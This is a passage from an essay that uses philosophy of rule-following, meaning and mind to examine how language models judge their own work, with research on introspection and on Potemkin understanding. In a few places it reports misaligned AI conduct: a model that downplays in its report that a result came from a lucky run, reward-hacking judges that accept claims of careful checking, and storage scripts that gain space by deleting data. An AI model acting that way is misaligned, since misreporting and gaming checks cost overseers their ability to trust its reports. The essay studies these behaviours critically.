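*What can Wittgenstein teach us about LLM safety research* raises a related objection to OpenAI's work on training models to confess to misbehaviour. OpenAI checks a confession against the model's written reasoning and its observable behaviour, and the post objects that consistency with a model's other outputs doesn't reveal a deeper truth about the model. This is a good objection to relying on the written reasoning, which came from the same weights. It is weaker against observable behaviour, because if a model confesses to deleting a file, for example, anyone can check whether the file is gone.

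### Taking one's own answer as evidence

A model may also mistake its own output for information about the world. Esanu's *Scrutinizing the foundations* explains this with a toy problem from Ortega and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model watches an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so it learns that opening a box always yields a prize.

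The model then has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. Its chance of success is one half. But if it interprets its own choice as it interpreted the expert's, it will conclude that the prize is certainly in the box it chose. In the notation of causal inference,

P(prize | choice) = 1, but P(prize | do(choice)) = 1/2

The first probability describes choices the model observed, which reflected the expert's knowledge. The "do" in the second means the model made the choice itself, without that knowledge.

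Something similar could happen when a model writes an answer in an expert's style. Confident wording in its training text was often a sign that the writer knew the subject, but in the model's own answer it shows only how the model writes. This might contribute to the self-correction blind spot, though the experiments on planted errors don't test it directly.

A model repeatedly retrained on its own text could drift further and further from human usage. Esanu calls this a private language in a "weak" sense, but denies that it is one in Wittgenstein's sense, because nobody can follow a rule that only their own opinion enforces. The argument describes a possible failure without showing how often it happens, and its examples come from models of the GPT-3.5 generation. One remedy is to let the model act, show it what the expert would have done and penalise the difference, so that it learns how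 good its own choices are.

### Kripke's plus and quus

The expert's choice gives the model something to be wrong about, but it is harder to say which standard a model has learned from a finite number of examples. Saul Kripke raised this problem about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* describes his example of someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, *quus*:

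x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

If she meant quus, her answer should have been 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125. He asks what makes it true that she meant addition, given that all her past answers fit both functions.

She might reply that she was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that a disposition is a fact about what she would do, whereas what she meant determines what she ought to do. He calls the relation between meaning and future action "normative, not descriptive". People are also disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions determined meaning, someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit would be calculating some other function correctly, and so would have made no mistake.

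The same problem arises for a judge that accepts any answer that includes a claim of careful checking. It could be a poor judge of correctness, or a perfect judge of whether an answer is "correct or includes such a claim". Its behaviour fits both descriptions, and so do its training marks if no answer in the training data included such a claim. Developers who call its verdicts mistaken are therefore relying on a standard other than its dispositions. Sharpening can't supply that standard, because it only strengthens a disposition the model already has.

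In the "sceptical solution" that Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, a community can say that someone means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Developers do much the same when they compare an AI judge's marks with experts' marks. But this comparison gives little guidance on work that the experts can't mark.

Many philosophers doubt that meaning implies an "ought". *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning* complains that neither Kripke nor his followers had spelled out the argument in full. *Semantic Normativity* points out that "horse" can be true only of horses without it following that anyone should apply the word only to horses. A speaker might have a good reason to lie. Paul Boghossian defended the normative view in 1989 and had rejected it by 2005, as Verheggen recounts in *Was Wittgenstein a Normativist about Meaning?*

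This dispute does not settle the problem for judges. The critics still accept that calling a cow a horse is false, whatever the speaker was disposed or obliged to say. Boghossian also observed that the sceptical arguments apply to anything said to have content, "whether it was mental or not" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*). So if a model's mark of 1 means "this proof is valid", something has to make it mean that.

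### Davidson on error

The philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) set a more demanding condition, arguing in *Thought and Talk* (1975) that nobody can have a belief without understanding that beliefs may be false. His 1982 paper *Rational Animals* connects this with surprise. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, then empty the pocket and find none. To be surprised, in his sense, I must recognise that my belief was false.

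Davidson thought this idea of error arises between speakers. Suppose a creature makes the same sound each time a cow appears. It might be reacting to the cow or to the pattern of light reaching its eyes, and with only one creature, nothing determines which. If a second creature reacts both to the cow and to the first creature's sound, the cow is the shared cause of their reactions. When their reactions later differ in front of the same animal, one of them can be wrong. Davidson called this arrangement *triangulation*. He considered it necessary for thought but not sufficient, because the two creatures also need to communicate in a language.

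A conversation between two copies of a model is a poor substitute for one between two people. The copies tend to react alike, and if neither can observe or test anything, both have only the same text to work from.

The weakness of Davidson's view is that it denies beliefs to dogs and infants. A dog that chases a cat and then barks at the wrong tree seems to have made a mistake about where the cat went, even if the dog has no concept of a mistake. If so, a system can be wrong without understanding that it could be wrong.

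### Millikan and Dretske on function

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske offer accounts of error that don't require such understanding. They base error on function, the job a state or organ has because of its history. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. So a heart fails if it stops pumping, but not if it pumps well in silence.

Millikan, who set out her theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), applies this idea to signals. A beaver slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. The signal persists because some earlier slaps sent beavers to safety when there was danger. A slap when there is no danger is therefore a false alarm, even if most slaps are. The standard comes from the condition that explains the signal's past success, not from how the system usually behaves. This gives Millikan an answer to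 Kripke's problem about dispositions.

Dretske gives learning a similar role. An animal that eats a bitter berry may learn to avoid berries of that colour. Learning makes an internal state cause the avoidance because that state indicated bitter berries. If a berry of the same colour later triggers the state but isn't bitter, the state misrepresents the berry as bitter.

He also recognised that a system's history may not determine exactly what its function is. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, this guides them down, away from oxygen that would kill them. In the southern hemisphere, the same magnets would guide them up towards the oxygen. The magnets would then be failing if their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north.

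### Bickhard on detectable error

Mark Bickhard objects that a history of selection can't help a system notice its own mistakes. Two systems could be identical now but have different histories, and the difference would not affect what either does. He therefore looks for a kind of error that the system can detect.

On his account, a system represents the world by anticipating the results of its possible actions. A frog ready to catch a fly anticipates that flicking out its tongue will bring food. If it gets a pebble, the anticipated result doesn't occur, and the frog can respond to that failure. By contrast, a bacterium that swims towards higher concentrations of sugar may also swim towards saccharin, which doesn't feed it. An observer can detect this mistake, but the bacterium can't.

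Bickhard also ties function to self-maintenance. Finding food, for example, helps keep a frog alive. A program's accuracy does not help maintain it in this way if people keep it running whether its predictions are right or wrong. This condition would exclude most current AI systems. But it bears more directly on whether anything matters to a system than on whether its verdicts are accurate, and one can accept the requirement of detectable error without accepting this one.

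### Three kinds of judge

The philosophers' conditions give different results for the judges in self-improving systems.

| System | Davidson | Millikan and Dretske | Bickhard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on human labels | Judge and examiner respond to the same work, but the judge may have no concept of error | Can fail, because training kept what matched the labels | Can register errors in training, but not afterwards unless results come back |
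| Critic in a game | No second speaker | Can fail, because training kept what predicted results | Can register errors from the results of its moves, but has no stake in them |
| Closed loop | No independent speaker and no shared world to consult | Can fail, but possibly only at being consistent | Can register disagreement among its own outputs, but no other error |

The critic is the clearest case of a machine with a standard for its own judgments. If AlphaGo Zero had rated a kind of position as a near-certain win and kept losing from it, the ratings would have been wrong, and training on those losses would have changed them. The program doesn't need to understand what losing means for this to be true.

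The judge trained on human labels also has a standard, but it is less clear what that standard is. DeepSeekMath-V2's judge was rewarded for matching a mathematician's mark. Suppose the mathematician overlooked a flaw and gave a proof full marks, while the judge found the flaw and gave it 0. The judge failed if its function is to predict marks, but succeeded if its function is to assess proofs. The reward would have counted this case as a failure.

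Dretske suggested a partial solution to such ambiguity. When a system can learn many different cues for the same thing, its function is more plausibly to indicate that thing than to indicate any one cue. By the same reasoning, a judge trained on marks from examiners with different blind spots is more plausibly assessing validity, because validity is the main thing those marks have in common.

A closed loop may have a standard that nobody wants. The model that collapsed under majority-vote training did exactly what selection for agreement favoured. Its verdicts had started with another standard, drawn from the human uses of the word "correct" in its pretraining, but the loop had no way to enforce that standard once it conflicted with agreement.

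Wittgenstein asked why his right hand can't give his left hand money (§268). One hand can write a deed of gift and the other a receipt, but the practical consequences of a gift don't follow. A reward that a model gives itself does change the model's weights, but that change is not evidence that the work was good.

### Does judging truth require a higher-order language?

Alhajir, Dodgson and colleagues (2025), in *Generalising from Self-Produced Data*, give a more general reason why a language model can't judge truth. They start from the logician Alfred Tarski's result that certain formal languages can't define their own truth. That requires a *metalanguage*, a richer language for talking about the first. They argue that a language model does all its reasoning at one level and has no metalanguage, so it can't establish that "1 + 1 = 328" is false, only that the statement is improbable given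 the model's training data.

Tarski showed that a language that can express arithmetic cannot define truth for all of its own sentences at once. Suppose it had a predicate, True, that applied to exactly its true sentences. One could then construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not True". If L were true, True would not apply to it, and if L were false, True would apply to it. Both cases contradict the assumption, so no such predicate can exist.

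This doesn't prevent anyone from proving or refuting particular sentences. Ordinary arithmetic proves that 1 + 1 = 2 and that 2 ≠ 328, so it refutes "1 + 1 = 328" without using the word "true". A pocket calculator can do the same. Language models also aren't confined to a single level of language, since English can serve as a metalanguage for arithmetic. English contains its own word "true", which leads to paradoxes, but English speakers face the same paradoxes and still reject false sums.

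The argument also confuses two kinds of probability. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, such as "false" after a question about the sum. If it writes "false" with a probability of 99.9 per cent, it is still answering categorically that the statement is false. Whether the answer is reliable depends on how the model arrived at it.

A metalanguage wouldn't make an unreliable judge reliable either. Someone who believes that 7 × 8 = 54 can assert in a metalanguage that "7 × 8 = 54" is true. To find the mistake, he needs to redo the calculation correctly or consult something that doesn't share his error.

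The system that Alhajir and colleagues propose supports this reply. Their model writes scripts to take over computer storage, and an automated checker measures whether each script has gained any space. This requires no theory of truth. But the researchers hold that "fitness beats truth" and count every script that gains space as correct, even if it does so by deleting the data already there.

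## Does a system that judges its own work understand it?

A system can judge its own work correctly without understanding it. The automated checker that measured free storage space judged scripts quite reliably, but few people would say it understood them. It is harder to say whether a system would understand its work if it could also explain its verdicts, revise its standards and report its doubts. The answer depends partly on what "understand" means. Some philosophers mean an ability that questions and tests can reveal, while others mean something that no test of outputs could show.

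### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's oral examination

In a June 1949 lecture, *The Mind of Mechanical Man*, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he could agree that a machine equals a brain only if it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and could "not only write it but know that it had written it". It would also have to enjoy its successes and "be made miserable by its mistakes".

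Gonçalves's *Can machines think?* traces the dispute that followed. When *The Times* asked Turing for a reply, he said he didn't think one could draw the line even at sonnets. He added that the comparison was perhaps a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet. The *British Medical Journal* doubted that he meant this seriously. If he did, it raises a problem for self-evaluation, because a machine that approves of a poem people dislike may have appreciated something they missed, or it may be a bad judge.

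Turing and Jefferson met at a discussion in Manchester that October. According to the notes of Turing and others in *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Turing said that a machine that reached a contradiction could go back and look at what had led to it. Jefferson thought this counted against the machine, and asked whether human beings did this kind of thing. Turing answered that mathematicians did, and the notes record a murmured question about whether mathematicians are human beings.

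In his 1950 paper, Turing answered Jefferson's demand with an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined questioning a machine about its own sonnet, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner says that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

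The machine in this example is evaluating its own work, and the examiner learns far more from its reasons than from a mark of 9 out of 10. The examiner also keeps changing the question, so a memorised defence of "summer's day" would not help with the one about Christmas.

Turing argued that anyone who rejected such evidence from a machine would have to reject it from other people too, because nobody can feel another person's thoughts. *Can Machines Think*, an early reply, denied that the cases are alike. If a machine produced the words "I feel toothache", we would not give them the significance they have from a person, and might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. This is a good reason not to trust a single statement, but a weaker reason not to trust a long examination, since a record can't answer questions that nobody anticipated. But even a long examination mainly tests whether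 the machine knows why the line works. It doesn't establish whether the machine is pleased with the line, which Jefferson also required.

### A judge in the Chinese Room

The best-known argument against relying on such examinations comes from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back other symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer running the rules as a program does only what he does, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

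Suppose Searle's Chinese room also judges its own answers. Searle uses his rulebook to write four answers to each question. A second rulebook tells him how to compare each answer with the question and mark it with one of three symbols. He sends out the answer marked with a certain symbol and keeps the rest. A third rulebook tells him to change the rules that led to the other answers. The room now produces, judges and selects answers and updates its own rules, and its answers may well improve over time.

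Searle would still not know that he was marking anything. One symbol might mean "complete and rigorous" and another "fatally flawed", but to him they are only shapes. If someone swapped the two symbols in the instruction about which answer to pass out, he would start sending out the worst answers without noticing. His general reply, that a person could follow any formal rules a computer follows without understanding anything, would therefore apply to the judge as well. A rulebook for grading only adds more handling of symbols, however well it grades.

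The most common answer, the *systems reply*, is that Searle doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system, including the rules and the paper, does. Searle responded that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes several replies to Searle. Copeland points out that something inside a person can have an ability the person lacks. For example, parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them on paper. David Cole imagines people asking the room "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle or express his beliefs. Cole argues that if anyone understands the conversation, it is a separate mind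 that the running program creates. This *virtual mind reply* changes the claim Searle has to refute from "whatever runs the program understands Chinese" to "running the program creates understanding of Chinese".

Adding a judge gives Cole's argument some further support. Suppose the room rejects a draft because its joke would hurt a grieving questioner. Searle can't have made that judgment, because he doesn't know about the joke or the grief. We would also predict the room's next rejections much better by thinking about tact than about the shapes of symbols. This doesn't prove Cole right, because Searle could say that the tact belongs to the people who wrote the rulebook or, if the rules came from training, to the people who wrote the training text.

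An outside check wouldn't settle the dispute either. Defenders of the *robot reply* propose giving the computer cameras and arms so that it can connect its words with things. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols, and he could say the same about the result of a game or a program run. Such results can help make the room's verdicts correct without showing that anything in the room understands them.

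Both sides would therefore predict the same behaviour from the room, so no experiment on its outputs can decide between them. Experiments can still test narrower kinds of understanding, such as whether a system can apply a concept it has defined. In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a collection by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, David Chalmers predicted that GPT-3 and its successors would force people to "fragment and re-engineer our concepts of understanding". Amanda Askell similarly thought it was hard to say whether GPT-3 understood language without a more precise account of understanding.

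### Letter Spirit

Douglas Hofstadter, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the defenders of the systems reply, made self-evaluation part of his account of creativity. In *Perception and Creation of Diverse Alphabetic Styles*, a paper from the early 1990s, McGraw and Hofstadter complained that many supposedly creative programs "don't know anything about what they are doing". They meant that these programs knew nothing about their subject and had no representation of their own actions or products.

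McGraw and Hofstadter argued that a creative program must have rich, flexible concepts and be able to judge its own tentative output. It should accept the output, reject it or find a plausible way to improve it, alternating suggestions with judgments until it reaches a satisfactory result. They argued that a program that met these requirements would be making its own decisions.

They planned a program called Letter Spirit to model this process. Given one or more letters in a certain style, it would design the rest of the lowercase alphabet to match. Each letter is made of short line segments on a grid 3 points wide and 7 points high, and each of the 56 possible segments is either on or off. The grid is too coarse for tiny adjustments. Removing one segment can turn an "e" into a "z", and adding another can turn the "z" into an "a". The program therefore has to judge what makes a shape an "a".

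The design divides the work among four parts. The *Imaginer* explores ideas for a letter, and the *Drafter* turns an idea into segments. The *Examiner* identifies which letter the shape looks like, and the *Adjudicator* judges whether it fits the style.

If the Drafter leaves a gap in the upright stroke of a "b" and the shape still looks like a "b", the Adjudicator can record the gap as a possible feature of the style. If similar gaps appear in other letters, the gap may become a *theme*, which guides the design of later letters and can lead the program to redraw earlier ones. The first letter may have had no hint of this theme, so the program's standard of good style develops partly from its own work.

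A standard that changes with the work might drift, as it did for the judge that ended up rejecting nearly every reply. Letter Spirit has some protection against this because its style can develop freely only as long as every shape is still recognisable as its letter, and its knowledge of letters comes from people.

McGraw and Hofstadter had only begun to build the program when they wrote the paper, so the paper states what creativity requires but gives no evidence that a machine met those requirements. A later working version rated each draft for both letter and style. It has some of what Turing's examiner was looking for, since it represents the parts of a letter and can detect which of them is unsatisfactory. But its understanding, if it has any, covers only shapes on a grid and not what people use letters for.

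Dan Ventura (2016) proposed a scale for creative systems in *Mere Generation*. Systems at the bottom copy, memorise or produce random output. Those above them generalise from examples, and those higher still filter their own outputs by evaluating them. The highest levels also require background knowledge and some ability to perceive what the system makes. Ventura concluded that asking whether a system exceeds "mere generation" was probably no longer useful to the field.

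A language model that writes 100 answers and selects the best with its own scores would count as filtering, but so would one whose judge accepts any answer that claims to have been carefully checked. Filtering is therefore weak evidence of understanding. Letter Spirit's requirement that a program repair its work is a better test, because the program needs some representation of what is wrong in order to fix it.

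### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thinks that even this would not be judgment. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes *reckoning*, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from *judgment*, which requires a commitment to the world. A system with judgment must distinguish its representation of a thing from the thing itself, and must care whether the representation is right. Smith draws on John Haugeland, who complained that computers don't care about anything.

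For example, a program might calculate a dose of medicine and flag any result above a fixed limit by comparing the two numbers. A pharmacist who sees the same result may stop because the patient could be harmed, and would also question the limit if it seemed wrong for that patient. Smith argued that neither the AI systems of 2019 nor the designs then under discussion would produce this kind of judgment.

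Claude Fable 5's behaviour in Epoch AI's test seems to support Smith's distinction. In its notes, the model separated a real improvement from a lucky run, but it gave that difference little weight in its report.

But a dishonest scientist might do the same, and we wouldn't normally conclude that the scientist didn't understand the evidence. So a judge may need to be committed to the truth for us to trust it, but not for it to understand. Smith could reply that the scientist learned what evidence is by caring about the truth on other occasions. That is plausible for people, but there may be other ways to learn it.

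Researchers could test a system's commitment to the truth by giving it a reason to ignore the truth. For example, they could check whether a model that finds an error in work that has already received full marks reports the error when doing so lowers its score. A positive result would still be ambiguous, because developers can reward such honesty directly, as DeepSeekMath-V2 did.

### Producing work without understanding it

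Peter West and colleagues (2023) tested models in a way that resembles Turing's oral examination. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, they point out that people usually have to understand a kind of work before they can produce it at an expert level. Generative models train directly on expert work, so they might learn to produce it without the same understanding. The researchers asked models to choose the right output from several options and to answer questions about outputs models had generated.

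GPT-4 and the image generators often produced better work than people. But models were worse than people at choosing between outputs, and they made mistakes people rarely made when answering questions about generated content. In the image tests, one model drew the pictures and another answered questions about them, so only the language tests bear on self-evaluation. The models are from 2023, so the results can't show how large the difference is today.

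These results are consistent with the finding that models can confirm an invented fact before they can produce it, because West and colleagues compared models with people. Suppose a model scores 70 per cent when answering questions and 85 per cent when judging answers, while people score 60 and 95 per cent. The model is better at judging than at answering, even though it beats people only at answering.

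Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) use the term *Potemkin understanding* for cases where a model passes a test but lacks the understanding that passing would indicate in a person. Exams work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. If someone can define a haiku and answer a few well-chosen questions about it, they almost certainly know what a haiku is. Mancoridis and colleagues call such questions *keystones*. A model may answer all the keystones correctly and still fail on other questions in a way no person would.

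"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. But after a correct definition, they failed at about 40 per cent of the tasks that required writing or editing an example. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they were given, compared with the half they would have misclassified by guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

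The researchers also had each model write examples and non-examples of a concept, then asked it separately to classify what it had written. GPT-4o's classifications conflicted with its original answers about a third of the time. For two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, this happened at most about 2 per cent of the time.

Such disagreement can come from sound self-evaluation. GPT-4o's second verdict on its rhyme was correct, and a loop could have used it to fix the poem. The disagreement is harmful when the model rejects a good example. In both cases, it shows that being able to define a concept, produce an example of it or recognise one doesn't guarantee being able to do the others. Turing's examiner would therefore need to ask a machine more varied questions than a student, because a few good answers from a machine are weaker evidence that it would answer other questions well.

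### Introspection

When a model explains how it solved a problem, it may also describe a valid method that it didn't use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two together gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is how people explain addition but not how the model had done it.

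A model's report about its internal state counts as introspection only if it depends on that state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested this by changing the state and checking whether the report changed too. He recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

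Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time when the injection had the right strength and location. It did not claim to detect an injected concept in control trials with no injection. Sometimes it reported an injected concept before it had written anything related to it, so it couldn't have inferred the concept by reading its own reply.

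A positive report was therefore much more informative than a negative one. Suppose researchers inject a concept in 100 of 200 trials, and the model reports noticing it in 20 of those 100, with no false alarms in the rest. Every positive report is then correct, but a concept was also present in 80 of the 180 trials (44 per cent) in which the model reported nothing.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on Jefferson's demand that a machine know what it had written. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, sometimes with an invented reason. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal states as well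 as on the text. But the model could be fooled this way into claiming a word that Lindsey had written.

In later work on open models, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) found that models could detect that something unusual had happened inside them but were poor at identifying the concept, often guessing common, concrete words such as "apple". This kind of introspection might help a model decide to check its work, but it wouldn't reveal what was wrong.

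Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, set a much stricter standard. They define introspection as a system's capacity to simulate and evaluate its own operation, and suggest that lasting self-improvement without outside help may require it. Their starting point is Kleene's second recursion theorem. Let f be any computable procedure that takes a program and an input. The theorem guarantees that there is a program e for which, on every input x,

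φₑ(x) = f(e, x)

Here φₑ(x) is what e outputs for x. The program e behaves as if it had a full copy of its own code. If f simulates a program and proposes a change to it, then e simulates itself and proposes a change to itself. So it is logically possible for a program to examine itself completely. But Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general method can decide whether such a change is an improvement.

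They conclude that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", because there is no evidence that the models can recover and use an adequate description of how they work. They acknowledge that this conclusion depends on their assessment of how the models are built and doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

Understanding one's work doesn't seem to require complete introspection. People can't inspect most of what their brains do, yet they can tell that they have forgotten a name. Complete introspection also wouldn't be enough for Searle, who imagined memorising the whole rulebook and still not knowing which Chinese word meant "hamburger".

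### Animals that decline hard trials

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with animals, which can't answer questions about themselves. In 1995 J. David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to classify tones as high or low, and gave it a third response for declining a trial. It declined most often when the tones were hard to tell apart. Monkeys behaved similarly when they had to judge whether a pattern of dots was dense or sparse. Smith and colleagues interpreted this as *metacognition*, meaning the animals monitored their own uncertainty.

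Learning from reward could produce the same behaviour. Suppose a monkey gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and gains 0.1 for declining. If it is right with probability p on a certain pattern, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The average reward for answering is 0.9 for an easy pattern with p = 0.95, and 0 for a pattern on which the monkey can only guess. A monkey that learned only the average reward for each response to each pattern would decline whenever p was below 0.55. It would need to represent the patterns and their rewards, but not its own uncertainty.

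In 2010, Justin Couchman and colleagues, including Smith, tried to rule out this explanation by delaying feedback on difficult trials so that the monkeys couldn't connect each response with its result. The monkeys still declined the hardest trials. But Mike Le Pelley (2012) showed that a simple reinforcement learning model could reproduce the results. What the model learned about one pattern also affected its responses to similar patterns. Patterns in the middle resembled both dense and sparse ones, so neither answer had a strong advantage, and even a modest tendency to decline could outweigh both.

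Le Pelley's model shows that declining difficult trials isn't enough to establish metacognition in monkeys, though it doesn't show that they lack it. Smith and colleagues have since offered other evidence that they have it. When monkeys had to remember something else at the same time, they declined less often, but the extra task had little effect on an ordinary third response for patterns of medium density. This suggests that declining draws on working memory in a way that a simple habit would not.

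### Telling self-monitoring from learned cues in machines

Language models raise the same difficulty. A model that declines to give last week's lottery numbers may do so because it has learned that answers to such questions are usually wrong, without checking its memory. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives some evidence for a simple cue like this. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that recognised a familiar name suppressed a default tendency to decline. If the name was familiar but the model hadn't learned the answer, it could invent one.

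Researchers can copy a machine and control what each copy learns, which allows tests that would be impossible with monkeys. They could invent 200 facts, as Davidson and colleagues did with their imaginary medicines, and teach a different half to each of two copies of a model. Both copies would get the same 200 questions and could decline any of them. If declining depended only on the wording of a question, both copies would tend to decline the same ones. If a copy declined 80 of the 100 questions it had not learned to answer and only 10 of the others, the difference would have to come from its own memory. To rule out mere familiarity with the names, each copy should also learn unrelated facts about the names in the questions it was not taught to answer.

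Another approach is to test whether a model knows more about itself than an observer could. Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained other models to make the same predictions from records of that behaviour. The models predicted themselves better than the other models predicted them on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones. If a model assesses its own answers no better than an outsider with the same records, its judgments may be accurate, but they are not evidence of introspection.

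Christopher Ackerman (2025) adapted the animal experiments more directly. In one game, a model could answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and it received no feedback that would teach it which choice was better. Some recent models tended to hand over the questions they were more likely to get wrong, even after Ackerman allowed for how difficult the questions looked. The effect was modest and depended on the task.

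Training on reward could also produce real self-monitoring, because a model penalized for wrong answers can avoid some penalties by detecting its own uncertainty. A model's reward history therefore doesn't show whether it monitors itself, so researchers have to test what its verdicts depend on now.

A system might monitor its own work perfectly and still not understand it. A monkey can know that it will probably misjudge a pattern without knowing anything about density. Researchers can test for understanding by changing the work. Suppose a model rejects a proof because the case of odd numbers is missing. If that is its reason, adding the missing case should change its verdict, but renaming a variable should not. If the added case rests on a false argument, the model should reject the proof again for a different reason. Turing's examiner tested a poet's understanding in much the same way by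 asking about Christmas. A judge that passed many such tests would have shown the kind of understanding we look for in a student.
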